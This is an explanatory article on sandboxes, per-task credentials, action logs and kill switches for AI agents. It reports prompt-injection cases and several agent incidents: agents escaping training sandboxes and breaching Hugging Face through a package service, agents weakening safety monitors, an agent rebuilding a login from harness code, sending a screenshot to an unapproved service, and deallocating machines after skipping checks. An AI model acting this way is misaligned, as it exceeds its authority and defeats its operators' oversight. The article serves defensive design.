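# Platform controls for AI agents: sandboxes, per-task credentials, action logs and kill switches

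## AI agents, the systems they act on and the four controls

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and making tool calls in a loop. A tool call is a request by the model to run a command, read data or act on another system, and the model reads the result of each call before it chooses the next. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read, an agent has some of its output executed by other software, so it can move money, delete a file or send a message to a customer. Such a change outside the agent is called a side effect. There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions with the company's models, defines it simply as an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

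Four controls limit what an agent can do to the systems around it: sandboxes, credentials issued for one task, action logs and kill switches. Each acts on a different part of an agent deployment, so this section describes those parts first.

### The parts of a deployment

An agent that pays approved invoices for a company's accounts department, for example, is built around a language model, which takes in text and puts out text. The model has no connection to the bank, and its only information about the company comes from its training and the text it receives.

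The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, supplies context and tools, and passes on tool calls. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as a cycle of perceiving, retrieving, planning, acting and observing. The harness also has to limit the loop with a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout. Without these limits, an agent can loop indefinitely or start sub-agents until the budget runs out.

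The tools are named operations, each with a description and a set of fields for the model to fill in. The invoice agent might have four tools, for reading the invoice mailbox, looking up purchase orders, looking up vendors and making payments. The harness and any code the model writes run in an execution environment, which may be a laptop, a server or a container (a walled-off portion of a server). Credentials are the keys, passwords and tokens that other systems accept as proof of authority. The affected systems are those where the side effects happen, here the accounting software and the payment service.

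A company may run all of these parts itself or leave some to a model provider. Isolation comes from the execution environment and the controls around it. A harness alone does not provide it, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, points out.

### One tool call, from request to side effect

Suppose a manager has approved an invoice for €1,840 from an office supplier, and the agent has matched it to a purchase order. The next turn of the loop runs roughly as follows.

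1. The harness sends the model a block of text. It holds the task, the descriptions of the tools and the record of the work so far, including the contents of the invoice.
2. The model returns a structured request that names the payment tool and gives the vendor number, the amount and the invoice number.
3. The harness checks that the tool exists and that the fields have the right form. It may apply further rules, or pause until a person confirms.
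4. The harness, or a separate service that stores the company's credentials, attaches a credential and sends the request across the network to the payment service.
5. The payment service checks the credential and any limits the company has set, such as a list of permitted vendors or a ceiling per payment. If everything passes, it transfers the money.
6. A confirmation comes back, and the harness adds it to the text that the model will read on the next turn.

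Only the transfer changes anything outside the agent. Software could refuse the request at several points before then, but as soon as the transfer goes through, the company needs a refund to get the money back.

The block of text that starts the model's turn contains both the manager's instructions and the invoice, which an outsider wrote.

### How far agents work unattended

The evaluation group METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do a task that the model should complete half the time. Anthropic cites a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured in December 2025. The method is less reliable for newer models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the group's existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues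 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A time horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long an agent acts alone, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

Results from ordinary work are lower. In October 2026, coding agents inside OpenAI completed, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours and 35% of those estimated to take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In March the figures were 23% and 13%, though OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the everyday tasks of the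 research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Human supervision of agents varies. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Across almost a million tool calls from other companies' software, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude made those classifications, and the data are nearly a year old. New Claude Code users let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong, which works only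 if they can intervene quickly enough.

More recent spending data suggest that people are still nearby when agents work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that Sunday's share of weekly AI use by businesses fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of company card transactions. Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, infers that employees still start and supervise most of the work. A reader commented beneath the article that the work itself arrives on weekdays, so an agent that handled every item alone would show the same dip. That objection fits the invoice agent well, since few suppliers send bills on a Sunday.

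### The renewal that nobody authorised

OpenAI's guide describes an invoice agent that goes slightly beyond its job. When a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, the agent tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. If the vendor is permitted and the amount is within the limit, every component lets the payment through. But the renewal is a new contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to sign contracts.

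An employee doing the same job would recognise that renewing the subscription is a new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional software would also stop, because its developers wrote rules for matching invoices and a renewal matches none of them. The company wanted the agent because it can interpret situations its developers never foresaw. That ability also lets it infer that renewing the subscription serves the task, and nothing is certain to stop it from going ahead.

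An agent might stop and ask before acting. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but warned that it may not be stopping at the right moments. A company that relies on the agent to ask at the right moment has no control over the cases in which it doesn't. OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for anything that creates a new commitment, so routine invoices go through without that approval.

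### Three ways an agent does harm

The renewal is an honest mistake. The model misjudges the limits of its task while trying to do it, as a keen new hire might.

Prompt injection is text that an outsider puts in material the agent reads to steer it away from its user's instructions. A fraudulent invoice could include a line, in white type on a white page, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that the vendor record needs updating before payment. In an example from OpenAI, a code repository contains instructions for a coding agent to install an unapproved software package and switch off a security test. Telling the agent to ignore suspicious text is a weak defence. Better models and filters reduce the success rate of such attacks, but VentureBeat's *openai admits that prompt injection is here to stay* reports that OpenAI has compared the problem to scams and social engineering and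 called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Finally, the model may pursue something its operators did not want, with no attacker involved. Until recently this was largely a theoretical worry. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *The AI Agent Security Risks CX Leaders Need to Address* (Willing, 2026) describes how agents that escaped from OpenAI's model training breached the AI platform Hugging Face. It also lists three incidents, disclosed by early August, in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

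It is often hard to tell whether an agent that breaks through a boundary to finish its task misread the boundary or disregarded it. Both can leave the same traces, such as an identical request to the payment service.

### Reach, blast radius and completed effect

OpenAI's guide gives three measures of how much harm a deployment could do, whatever the cause. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent can bring about by itself before an independent person or system must make another decision.

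Only enforced limits reduce an agent's blast radius. Instructing the invoice agent to "never renew a contract" leaves its blast radius unchanged, because nothing outside the model enforces that instruction.

The measures can also differ for the same agent. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It has a broad reachable surface because it reads sensitive records. If a person must approve every outgoing message, that limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the records, and the data could still leave by any other permitted path.

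The maximum completed effect is easy to misjudge, as some invented figures show. Suppose the payment service refuses any single payment above €5,000 unless a manager approves it. An agent making one payment a second could still send €18 million in an hour without approval, if the account held that much. If the payment service also enforces a daily total of €20,000 across all payments, the agent can transfer at most that amount in a day. Neither limit accounts for the full effect of the renewal, since a €400 payment might commit the company to three years of a service it had planned to drop.

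### The four controls

Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* names three of the four controls in a short catalogue that ties each mechanism to the principles it serves. It ties sandboxing to safety and security, for example, and logging to accountability as well. Tying each control to a question is more practical for someone who runs an agent.

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside can reach. The invoice agent's sandbox might hold the day's invoices and block all connections except those to the few services the agent needs.

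A task-scoped credential is a short-lived proof that an agent is authorised to perform only named operations on one service for one task. The invoice agent would receive one when a task begins and lose it when the task ends, instead of holding a permanent key to the payment service.

An action log records what an agent did, for whom, under what authority and with what result. It should let an accountant trace a payment back to the person who started the task without reading thousands of lines of machine output.

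A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent that lets a person or an automatic rule stop the agent's actions. To be useful, it must take effect before the agent's next harmful side effect, which may be only a second away.

None of the four controls can replace another, as the renewal shows. The sandbox would allow it because the agent needs the payment service for its ordinary work. A credential for "payments up to €5,000" would also allow it, but one limited to invoices a manager had approved would block it, because the renewal has no approved invoice. The log would show who started the task and what the agent bought, but only after the purchase. The kill switch could stop the renewal only if somebody noticed it before the vendor accepted the contract.

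## Why limits must sit outside the agent's reach

The case for enforcing limits outside an agent is that nobody can guarantee what a model will do, and that a check the agent can read or change may fail along with the agent. If both are true, any limit on a serious effect needs an enforcement point, a component outside the agent that checks a request and allows or refuses it. The agent must not be able to alter that component.

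Instructions and training make some behaviour by a model less likely, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports results for Claude Opus 4.7, one of the company's 2026 models, on a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. Someone sending fraudulent invoices to an accounts department by email can easily make 100 attempts.

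The location of a check matters because the failure rates of two safeguards multiply only if they fail independently. Suppose an agent makes a harmful request in one task out of 100, and a check misses one harmful request in 100. If those failures are independent, harm gets through in one task out of 10,000. But suppose the check is a €5,000 payment limit in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs commands. An agent trying to finish a €6,000 payment may read the error message, find the file and raise the limit. The same misjudgement then causes both the harmful request and the failure of the check, so the rate of harm moves back towards one in 100.

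Microsoft describes a weakness in its own early design for an agent that maintains cloud systems. Software can check each of the agent's commands before it runs, but an agent on the same machine can inspect that software and then modify it, shut it down or bypass it.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a similar problem half a century ago, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run their own programs on it, so they could try to modify the operating system to skip its own checks.

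*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. In the invoice agent's row, the entry would be "read" for the mailbox, "pay approved invoices" for the payment service, and blank for new contracts.

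Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A Honeywell computer of the time shows how hard it is to meet all three. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write files, the program had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that memory check suspended, so the system did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system as the checking mechanism did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to test completely.

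Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles, three of which recur throughout the discussion of agents.

- Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For an agent, every path to a side effect must pass through an enforcement point. A payment limit in the payment tool achieves little if the agent can also pay through the accounting software.
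- Least privilege gives each program and user only the authority needed for the job. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it primarily as a way to limit the damage from accident or error.
- Fail-safe defaults refuse whatever nobody has explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps without anyone noticing.

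Saltzer and Schroeder thought a violation of the principles should prompt a careful review, which might find that the danger was unimportant or that the designers had dealt with it.

### The model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and two security groups, argues that the software around an agent's model should not trust the model, just as an operating system does not trust the programs it runs. The model proposes actions, and a reference monitor checks each one against an explicit policy before it happens. The monitor can consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, as long as together they cover every action that matters and the agent cannot bypass them.

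On this view, a prohibited action that the monitor blocks is not a security failure, even if an attacker fully controls the model. The monitor has to enforce the policy whether the request came from an attacker, a mistake or a misaligned goal.

The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents. In all of them, information flowed somewhere it should not have, and in more than half, the agent also had more privilege than it needed. Claude Code, for example, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations. But its developers had exempted a common network diagnostic, and instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent use it to leak passwords and keys.

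*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) applies least privilege to each step of a plan. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the agent should have only the calculator during the calculation. An instruction injected during that step cannot make the agent send an email, because the agent has no email tool.

Permissions are harder to specify for an agent than for a phone app, whose developer knows what it is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change along the way, so a person or a program has to turn it into exact rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that using a second language model to do this makes the monitor unpredictable too.

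### Four failures without an attacker

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. It investigates faults in cloud systems and can act to fix them. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and says they have mitigated over 35,000 incidents. The company has published four failures, none involving an attacker, that led it to redesign the product.

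The earliest case occurred during a test in which the agent was to propose changes to code on GitHub. Its short-lived credential expired. The harness was supposed to supply credentials, but the agent could read the harness's source code and used it to reconstruct the login procedure. It then asked a researcher to complete the login. The researcher did, and the agent saved the resulting credentials to its own files for reuse. The agent had not been separated from the system that grants its authority. Microsoft has since moved the agent's code into a separate small virtual machine and keeps real credentials outside it.

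In another case, an alert included a screenshot, and the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet, uploaded the screenshot and read back the text. It was a test image, so no customer lost anything, but the agent could have sent a customer's data to an unvetted company in the same way. The prompt had told the agent not to do this, but no network rule blocked unapproved destinations.

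The agent also found a credential that a customer had left in a code repository. It copied the credential into its investigation report, then saved it to memory with a reminder not to use it. The secret was now in two more places, and nobody would think to check either when replacing old credentials. The missing limit was a filter to remove secrets from a tool's output before it reaches the model. Blocking unknown destinations or keeping the agent's own credentials out of its reach would not have prevented this, because the secret was ordinary text in a file the agent was allowed to read. Microsoft is piloting such a filter internally, though it can remove only the secrets it detects.

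The last failure is the most troubling because the agent was authorized to do what it did. Its instructions were to deallocate virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing their hardware, after five safety checks. On one run, the logging service became unavailable after the third check. The agent matched the situation to a remembered case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. Nothing outside the agent required current results from all five checks before the request could proceed, and the request took a path that Microsoft's approval policy did not cover.

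Microsoft tells these stories about its own product to support the design it later built. They don't show how often such failures happen, because Microsoft doesn't say how many other runs went well or badly. But the argument holds as long as capable agents sometimes do these things during ordinary work, and a vendor has little reason to invent embarrassing examples of that.

### Better-trained models

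One objection is that these problems are temporary failings of weaker models, and that training will make outside limits unnecessary. The evidence for this view has become much stronger. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a browser succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. On a broader Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8.

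Zero successful attacks in the 129 scenarios doesn't guarantee that none will succeed. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and attackers don't choose their methods at random. Anderson made a similar point about teams hired to break into computers. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but if it fails, the system's security is still unknown.

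Results in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts at an attack in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface with extended reasoning, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

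Injection tests also leave out much of what goes wrong. In February 2026, as part of an internal exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic points out that the instructions came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect, and that a human contractor would have done the same. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the theft regardless of how the model interpreted the request.

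More capable models may also find more ways to reach a goal. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 why an unwanted scrollbar had appeared in a program. He left his desk and came back to find the agent opening browser windows on his computer, although he had not told it to use browser automation. The agent used what was available on the computer. It did no harm, and people want this sort of persistence from an agent.

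Training is making agents less likely to fail, but the damage a failure could do is growing because agents can reach more. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. If failures become ten times rarer while an agent gains control of ten times as much money, the expected loss stays the same, but the worst possible loss is ten times larger.

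Training an agent to use good judgement is still worthwhile, though it doesn't justify removing the outside limits. Those limits can only enforce the rules they have, and nobody can write a rule against every foolish action. When an agent chooses between two permitted payments, most of the protection available comes from the model's judgement.

Some critics doubt outside limits for the opposite reason, because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to break through them. They can point to the incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Sandboxes restricted the agents' direct network connections, but the agents could make a shared service for downloading software packages send internet requests for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure of complete mediation, least privilege and control over information flow, and concludes that the principles still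 hold. That diagnosis is fair but rather convenient, since almost any escape can be described afterwards as a path that somebody forgot to guard. The paper concedes that guarding every path is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

### Limits and usefulness

The other objection is that nobody will use an agent that can do very little, however safe it is. Microsoft accepts much of this. A person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. Those approvals may also provide little protection. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

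Microsoft argues that limits outside the agent allow it more autonomy within them. Azure SRE Agent can install software, start programs and inspect files in its virtual machine without asking permission, because the virtual machine limits what those actions can affect. Anthropic similarly reports that permission requests fell by 84% after it put Claude Code in a sandbox that confined file changes to the project and blocked network access by default. That figure doesn't show that the agent got more useful work done or caused less harm.

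The reply is also more convincing for some kinds of work than for others. A boundary around a virtual machine lets the agent experiment safely inside it, but restarting a customer's server affects something outside that boundary, and an agent that can never do that is of limited use. In production, Microsoft currently lets the agent read without approval, requires a person to approve every change and blocks deletions. It is building a system to let low-risk changes through, and describes this as the least settled part of its design. So far the added autonomy is clearest in investigation, where the agent can start work on an incident with nobody present.

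Microsoft says it still finds gaps in its enforcement. In one that it recently closed, an agent blocked from taking an action in one tool could take it through another channel that bypassed the check. In another, an external server that supplied tools to the agent could expand what those tools did after Microsoft had approved them, and the protocol connecting the server to the agent could not detect the change. In Anthropic's products, the widely used isolation software held up and the part that failed was a network proxy its own engineers had written, which suggests looking for such gaps in custom code.

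## Sandboxes: how strongly an agent's code is isolated

A sandbox separates the code an agent runs from the rest of the computer. It can isolate files, running processes, memory, computing resources and the kernel, though few sandboxes isolate all five equally well. The kernel is the core of an operating system. Programs have to send it a request, called a system call, to open a file, start another program or send data. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything the kernel manages, so the most important difference between sandboxes is whether the agent's code shares a kernel with the host, the machine the sandbox runs on.

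Suppose the invoice agent writes a short script to extract the totals from forty scanned invoices. The script needs those files and some processor time. It doesn't need the payroll folder, the memory of the accounting program running on the same server, or so much of the server's capacity that other software stops. A sandbox can deny the script all three, whatever code it contains.

A harness controls whether a tool call may run, while a sandbox limits what the resulting code can reach. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats these as separate layers and notes that some harnesses have no sandbox. If such a harness lets an agent run a project's tests, the tests can open any file the user can open, because approving a command doesn't restrict what it can access. A harness may also enforce less than its tool descriptions suggest. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of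 eleven coding agents, found that OpenCode describes its editing tool as rejecting edits to files the agent hasn't read, but the tool's code doesn't check this.

### From shared kernels to separate ones

The table lists the main designs, roughly from weakest to strongest isolation. The startup times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which benchmarked only Docker and its own tool, so the other times are looser estimates.

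| Design | What the agent's code shares with the host | What has to be trustworthy | Approximate startup time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (seccomp, Landlock, Seatbelt) | The kernel, and any files the rules allow | The host kernel and the rules | 6–30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | The kernel | The host kernel and the container software | 300 ms |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel's functions | gVisor and that part of the host kernel | 200 ms |
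| MicroVM (Firecracker) | The hardware and the software that runs virtual machines | That software and the processor | 100 ms |
| Confidential virtual machine | The hardware | The processor and its firmware | No figure |

Operating-system rules are the lightest option. On Linux, seccomp filters the system calls a program can make, and Landlock limits which folders it can read or change and which network ports it can use. Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. Wang and Zheng's tool Sandlock combines the two Linux mechanisms. It creates a process for the agent's command and applies the Landlock rules and the seccomp filter before the command starts. Some decisions depend on details known only once the program is running, such as the address it wants to contact. For a network connection, a supervisor process copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the program can't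 swap in another address after the check.

On a six-core Linux workstation, Sandlock added about 5 ms to a command's startup time, and starting a command in Docker took about 44 times as long as starting it under Sandlock. Startup time adds up because an agent may run dozens of commands a minute. At 30 commands a minute, starting a new container for each one at 300 ms would take nine seconds of every minute, compared with about 0.2 seconds for Sandlock. A database ran at essentially full speed under Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker.

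Sandlock also passed all ten of its developers' tests of what it should allow and block, but those tests covered expected cases, not a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng assume the host kernel has no exploitable flaw, and they recommend a microVM when one machine runs hostile code from many customers.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system and running processes, and can cap its use of the processor and memory. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives an example configuration with one processor core, 1 GiB of memory, 512 MiB of temporary disk space, read-only system files and no administrator rights. These settings stop a runaway script from taking resources that the rest of the machine needs. They do much less to protect against a kernel flaw, because every container on the host uses the same kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a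 kernel bug therefore affects all of them.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, which leaves the agent's code with far less of the host kernel to attack. The extra layer takes time. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes a security design for nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where gVisor added about 2 to 5 ms to opening a network connection. A response from the model took 500 to 3,000 ms, so even in the worst combination the delay was 1% of the wait. Reading files in sequence was 20 to 40% slower, which barely affected those agents because they spent most of their time waiting for the model. An agent that compiles large programs would notice it more. Maiti gives approximate figures without describing how they were obtained.

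A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. If the agent's code takes over that kernel, it still controls only its own virtual machine. To reach the host, it would also have to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, or through the few simulated devices attached to the machine. Microsoft chose microVMs over containers for Azure SRE Agent for this reason, and *Tracekit Box* uses Firecracker, a widely used microVM system, to give every job its own machine. Wang and Zheng estimate that a microVM starts faster than a Docker container. However, microVMs need hardware support for virtualisation, and their kernels and disk images have to be maintained.

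The ranking is only a guide. Containers are weaker than microVMs, but Prasakis argues in *SideKernel* (2026) that Seatbelt's kernel-enforced rules are much harder to rank against a microVM without first saying which threats matter. The quality of the implementation also counts, because a microVM with the whole home folder attached protects the user's documents less than strict Landlock rules would.

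### Confidential virtual machines and Airlock

An ordinary virtual machine protects the host from the code inside. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor also blocks the host's operating system and hypervisor from reading or changing the machine's memory. Arm, AMD and Intel each have a version. This protection was meant for customers who don't fully trust the computer they rent. It does not by itself restrain an agent and, if anything, makes the agent harder to inspect.

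*AgenTEE* (2026) uses confidential virtual machines to protect the parts of an agent from one another and from the host. On a prototype device with two small models, a query took at most 2.53% longer than with ordinary virtual machines and 5.15% longer than with plain processes. However, its threat model does not include a malicious agent.

Capable models have already escaped weaker sandboxes. In response, *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the agent in one confidential machine and the supervisor that enforces its limits in another. If they shared a machine, an agent that took over the operating system could also take over the supervisor. The host can't read or change the memory of either machine.

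The agent's machine has no network card or disk that it can use on its own. It gets its files and network access from the supervisor's machine, through memory that only the two machines share. When the agent opens a connection, the supervisor checks the destination against the user's policy, makes the connection from its own network card and passes the data back. A monitor in the supervisor's machine checks each file request before serving it. The agent holds only dummy credentials, and the supervisor substitutes the real ones in requests to approved services. These limits still apply if the agent gains complete control of its machine, including the kernel.

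Airlock's users have to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine. That machine contains a full Linux kernel, so the design falls well short of Anderson's requirement that people be able to test the checking mechanism completely. The design's advantage is that the agent can reach that kernel only through a small interface. The host can still stop either machine from running, and some hidden signalling through timing is still possible.

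The researchers could not test Airlock on the hardware it is meant for, because no processor with Arm's confidential computing features was on sale. They instead measured its performance on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board, using software in place of the missing features. They compared the results with those of the same agent software running entirely in one virtual machine.

| Measurement | Baseline | Airlock |
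|---|---|---|
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Average time per task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Average local processing time per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |

Throughput between the agent and its supervisor fell by 51 to 70%. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14%, but writes that had to reach the disk before the program could continue took about 2.5 times as long.

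Airlock slowed whole tasks by only 7% because calls to the model took up more than 70% of the time. That result comes from twelve tasks, each run six times, and the agent did not take the same steps on every run. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% faster with Airlock, which probably reflects this variation. The 33% rise in local processing time is a better guide to Airlock's own overhead. Adding a tamper-evident log of the agent's actions brought the average task time to 95.0 seconds. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware, but nobody can check that until suitable processors are available.

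### Why the harness belongs outside

Airlock keeps the agent's harness inside the agent's machine and moves only the enforcement out. Many hosted services also move out the harness, which often handles credentials, approvals and the record of the work. Microsoft's early design left the harness on the same machine as the agent's code, so the agent could rebuild the GitHub login.

Anthropic's Managed Agents service, which hosts long-running agents, also began with the harness, the session record and the sandbox in one container. This was simple to build, since the harness could edit files directly. But Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that credentials sat beside the code Claude generated, so a successful prompt injection could expose them and let an attacker start new, unrestricted sessions. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers had trouble diagnosing faults because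 the container they needed to open often held a customer's data.

In the current design, the harness runs outside the container and calls it like any other tool, sending a command and receiving text. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model, which can retry in a new container. The session record is also stored separately, so a replacement harness can continue from the last recorded event.

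The separation also made the service faster. Previously, the model could not start until its container was ready, even in sessions that never used the container. The median wait for the model's first output has fallen by about 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. Most of that gain presumably comes from sessions that don't need a container immediately, if at all, so an agent that runs code from the start would benefit less.

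OpenAI's developer guide, *Sandbox Agents*, similarly recommends keeping billing, human review, audit logs and recovery data with the harness, outside the sandbox. It describes running the harness inside the sandbox as convenient for prototypes, but a prototype that works well can easily end up in production with the harness still inside.

Running the harness outside the sandbox does not make the sandbox's output reliable. The invoice script might return a total of €18,400 instead of €1,840, and the harness would pass that figure to the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore treats both tool output and the model's replies as untrusted inputs to the harness.

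### Fresh sandboxes and warm pools

When a sandbox is reused, changes made in one session can affect the next. If a fraudulent invoice leads the agent to alter its totals script on Monday, the altered script may still be there on Tuesday. When several users share the sandbox, one user's session can also affect another user's session or expose that user's data. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends a new sandbox for every session. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users who must not share data, since generated code can read any files and credentials in its environment.

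Many tasks need yesterday's files, however. OpenAI's software for building agents can reconnect to a running sandbox or resume a saved one, and it creates a new one only if the developer supplies neither. It can also start a new sandbox from a saved copy of the workspace. All three ways of keeping the files can also bring back the altered script. Copying only the invoices and finished results into a clean sandbox is safer, but someone has to decide what to copy.

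The practical objection to fresh sandboxes is that they take time to start. Kubernetes is widely used open-source software for running containers across many machines, and it places them in units called pods. A new pod takes about a second to start, according to Kubernetes (2026). That hardly matters when a company updates a website, but a user waiting for an agent will notice the delay. The project's Agent Sandbox extension avoids most of it by keeping a warm pool of sandboxes started in advance.

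1. An administrator writes a template describing the sandbox, including its software and settings.
2. Kubernetes starts several sandboxes from the template and keeps them ready.
3. When an agent needs one, its harness or another service submits a claim that names the template.
4. Kubernetes assigns a waiting sandbox to that claim.

Agent Sandbox manages sandboxes but relies on other software to isolate the code, such as gVisor or Kata Containers (which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines), according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation. Two companies that use Agent Sandbox can therefore have quite different protection if they choose different isolation software.

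Google's version can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in one cluster of machines, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 ms, according to *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026). Royal and Hockin both work on the product at Google, and they don't describe the test conditions. A warm pool also costs money while it sits idle. Google reduces this cost by refilling the pool from a reserve of suspended virtual machines, which are cheaper to keep than running ones. If demand empties the pool, users have to wait for new sandboxes to start.

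Snapshots also shorten the wait. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that saves the memory of a sandbox after it has loaded common software libraries, then starts new sandboxes from that saved state. In a test on 15,000 scripts, it reduced startup time and total running time. Readie isolates code only as strongly as a container does, so its sandboxes still depend on a shared kernel.

### An agent on a laptop

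On a laptop, the agent usually works on the user's own files, and there may be no administrator to set up its sandbox. Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran an online survey before designing a sandbox for Macs. Of 68 respondents who used coding agents, 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 had never used one. Most of the non-users said they had never considered it. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal contacts, a start-up community and university groups, and treats the results as anecdotal. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among coding-agent users generally may well be lower.

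Current and former sandbox users complained most often about network settings, setting up their tools again and moving files in and out. SideKernel tries to remove these difficulties. One command starts a microVM with Claude Code already installed and the current folder attached. A small program outside the microVM holds the user's Claude credentials and adds them to the agent's requests, so they aren't stored in the sandbox. If the agent needs a file from elsewhere on the Mac, the user has to approve the transfer.

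Some of this convenience reduces the protection. The agent can read, change or delete anything in the attached folder, which probably contains the work the user cares about most. SideKernel also automatically makes network services started inside the sandbox available on the Mac, and Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could use this. Each launch creates a new microVM, but a save command carries installed packages and settings into later ones, including any harmful package the agent has installed.

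Sandlock partly solves the folder problem, though it runs on Linux. It can store an agent's file changes separately and let the user accept or discard them when the command ends. The original files stay unchanged until the user accepts, so the protection depends on the user reviewing the changes first.

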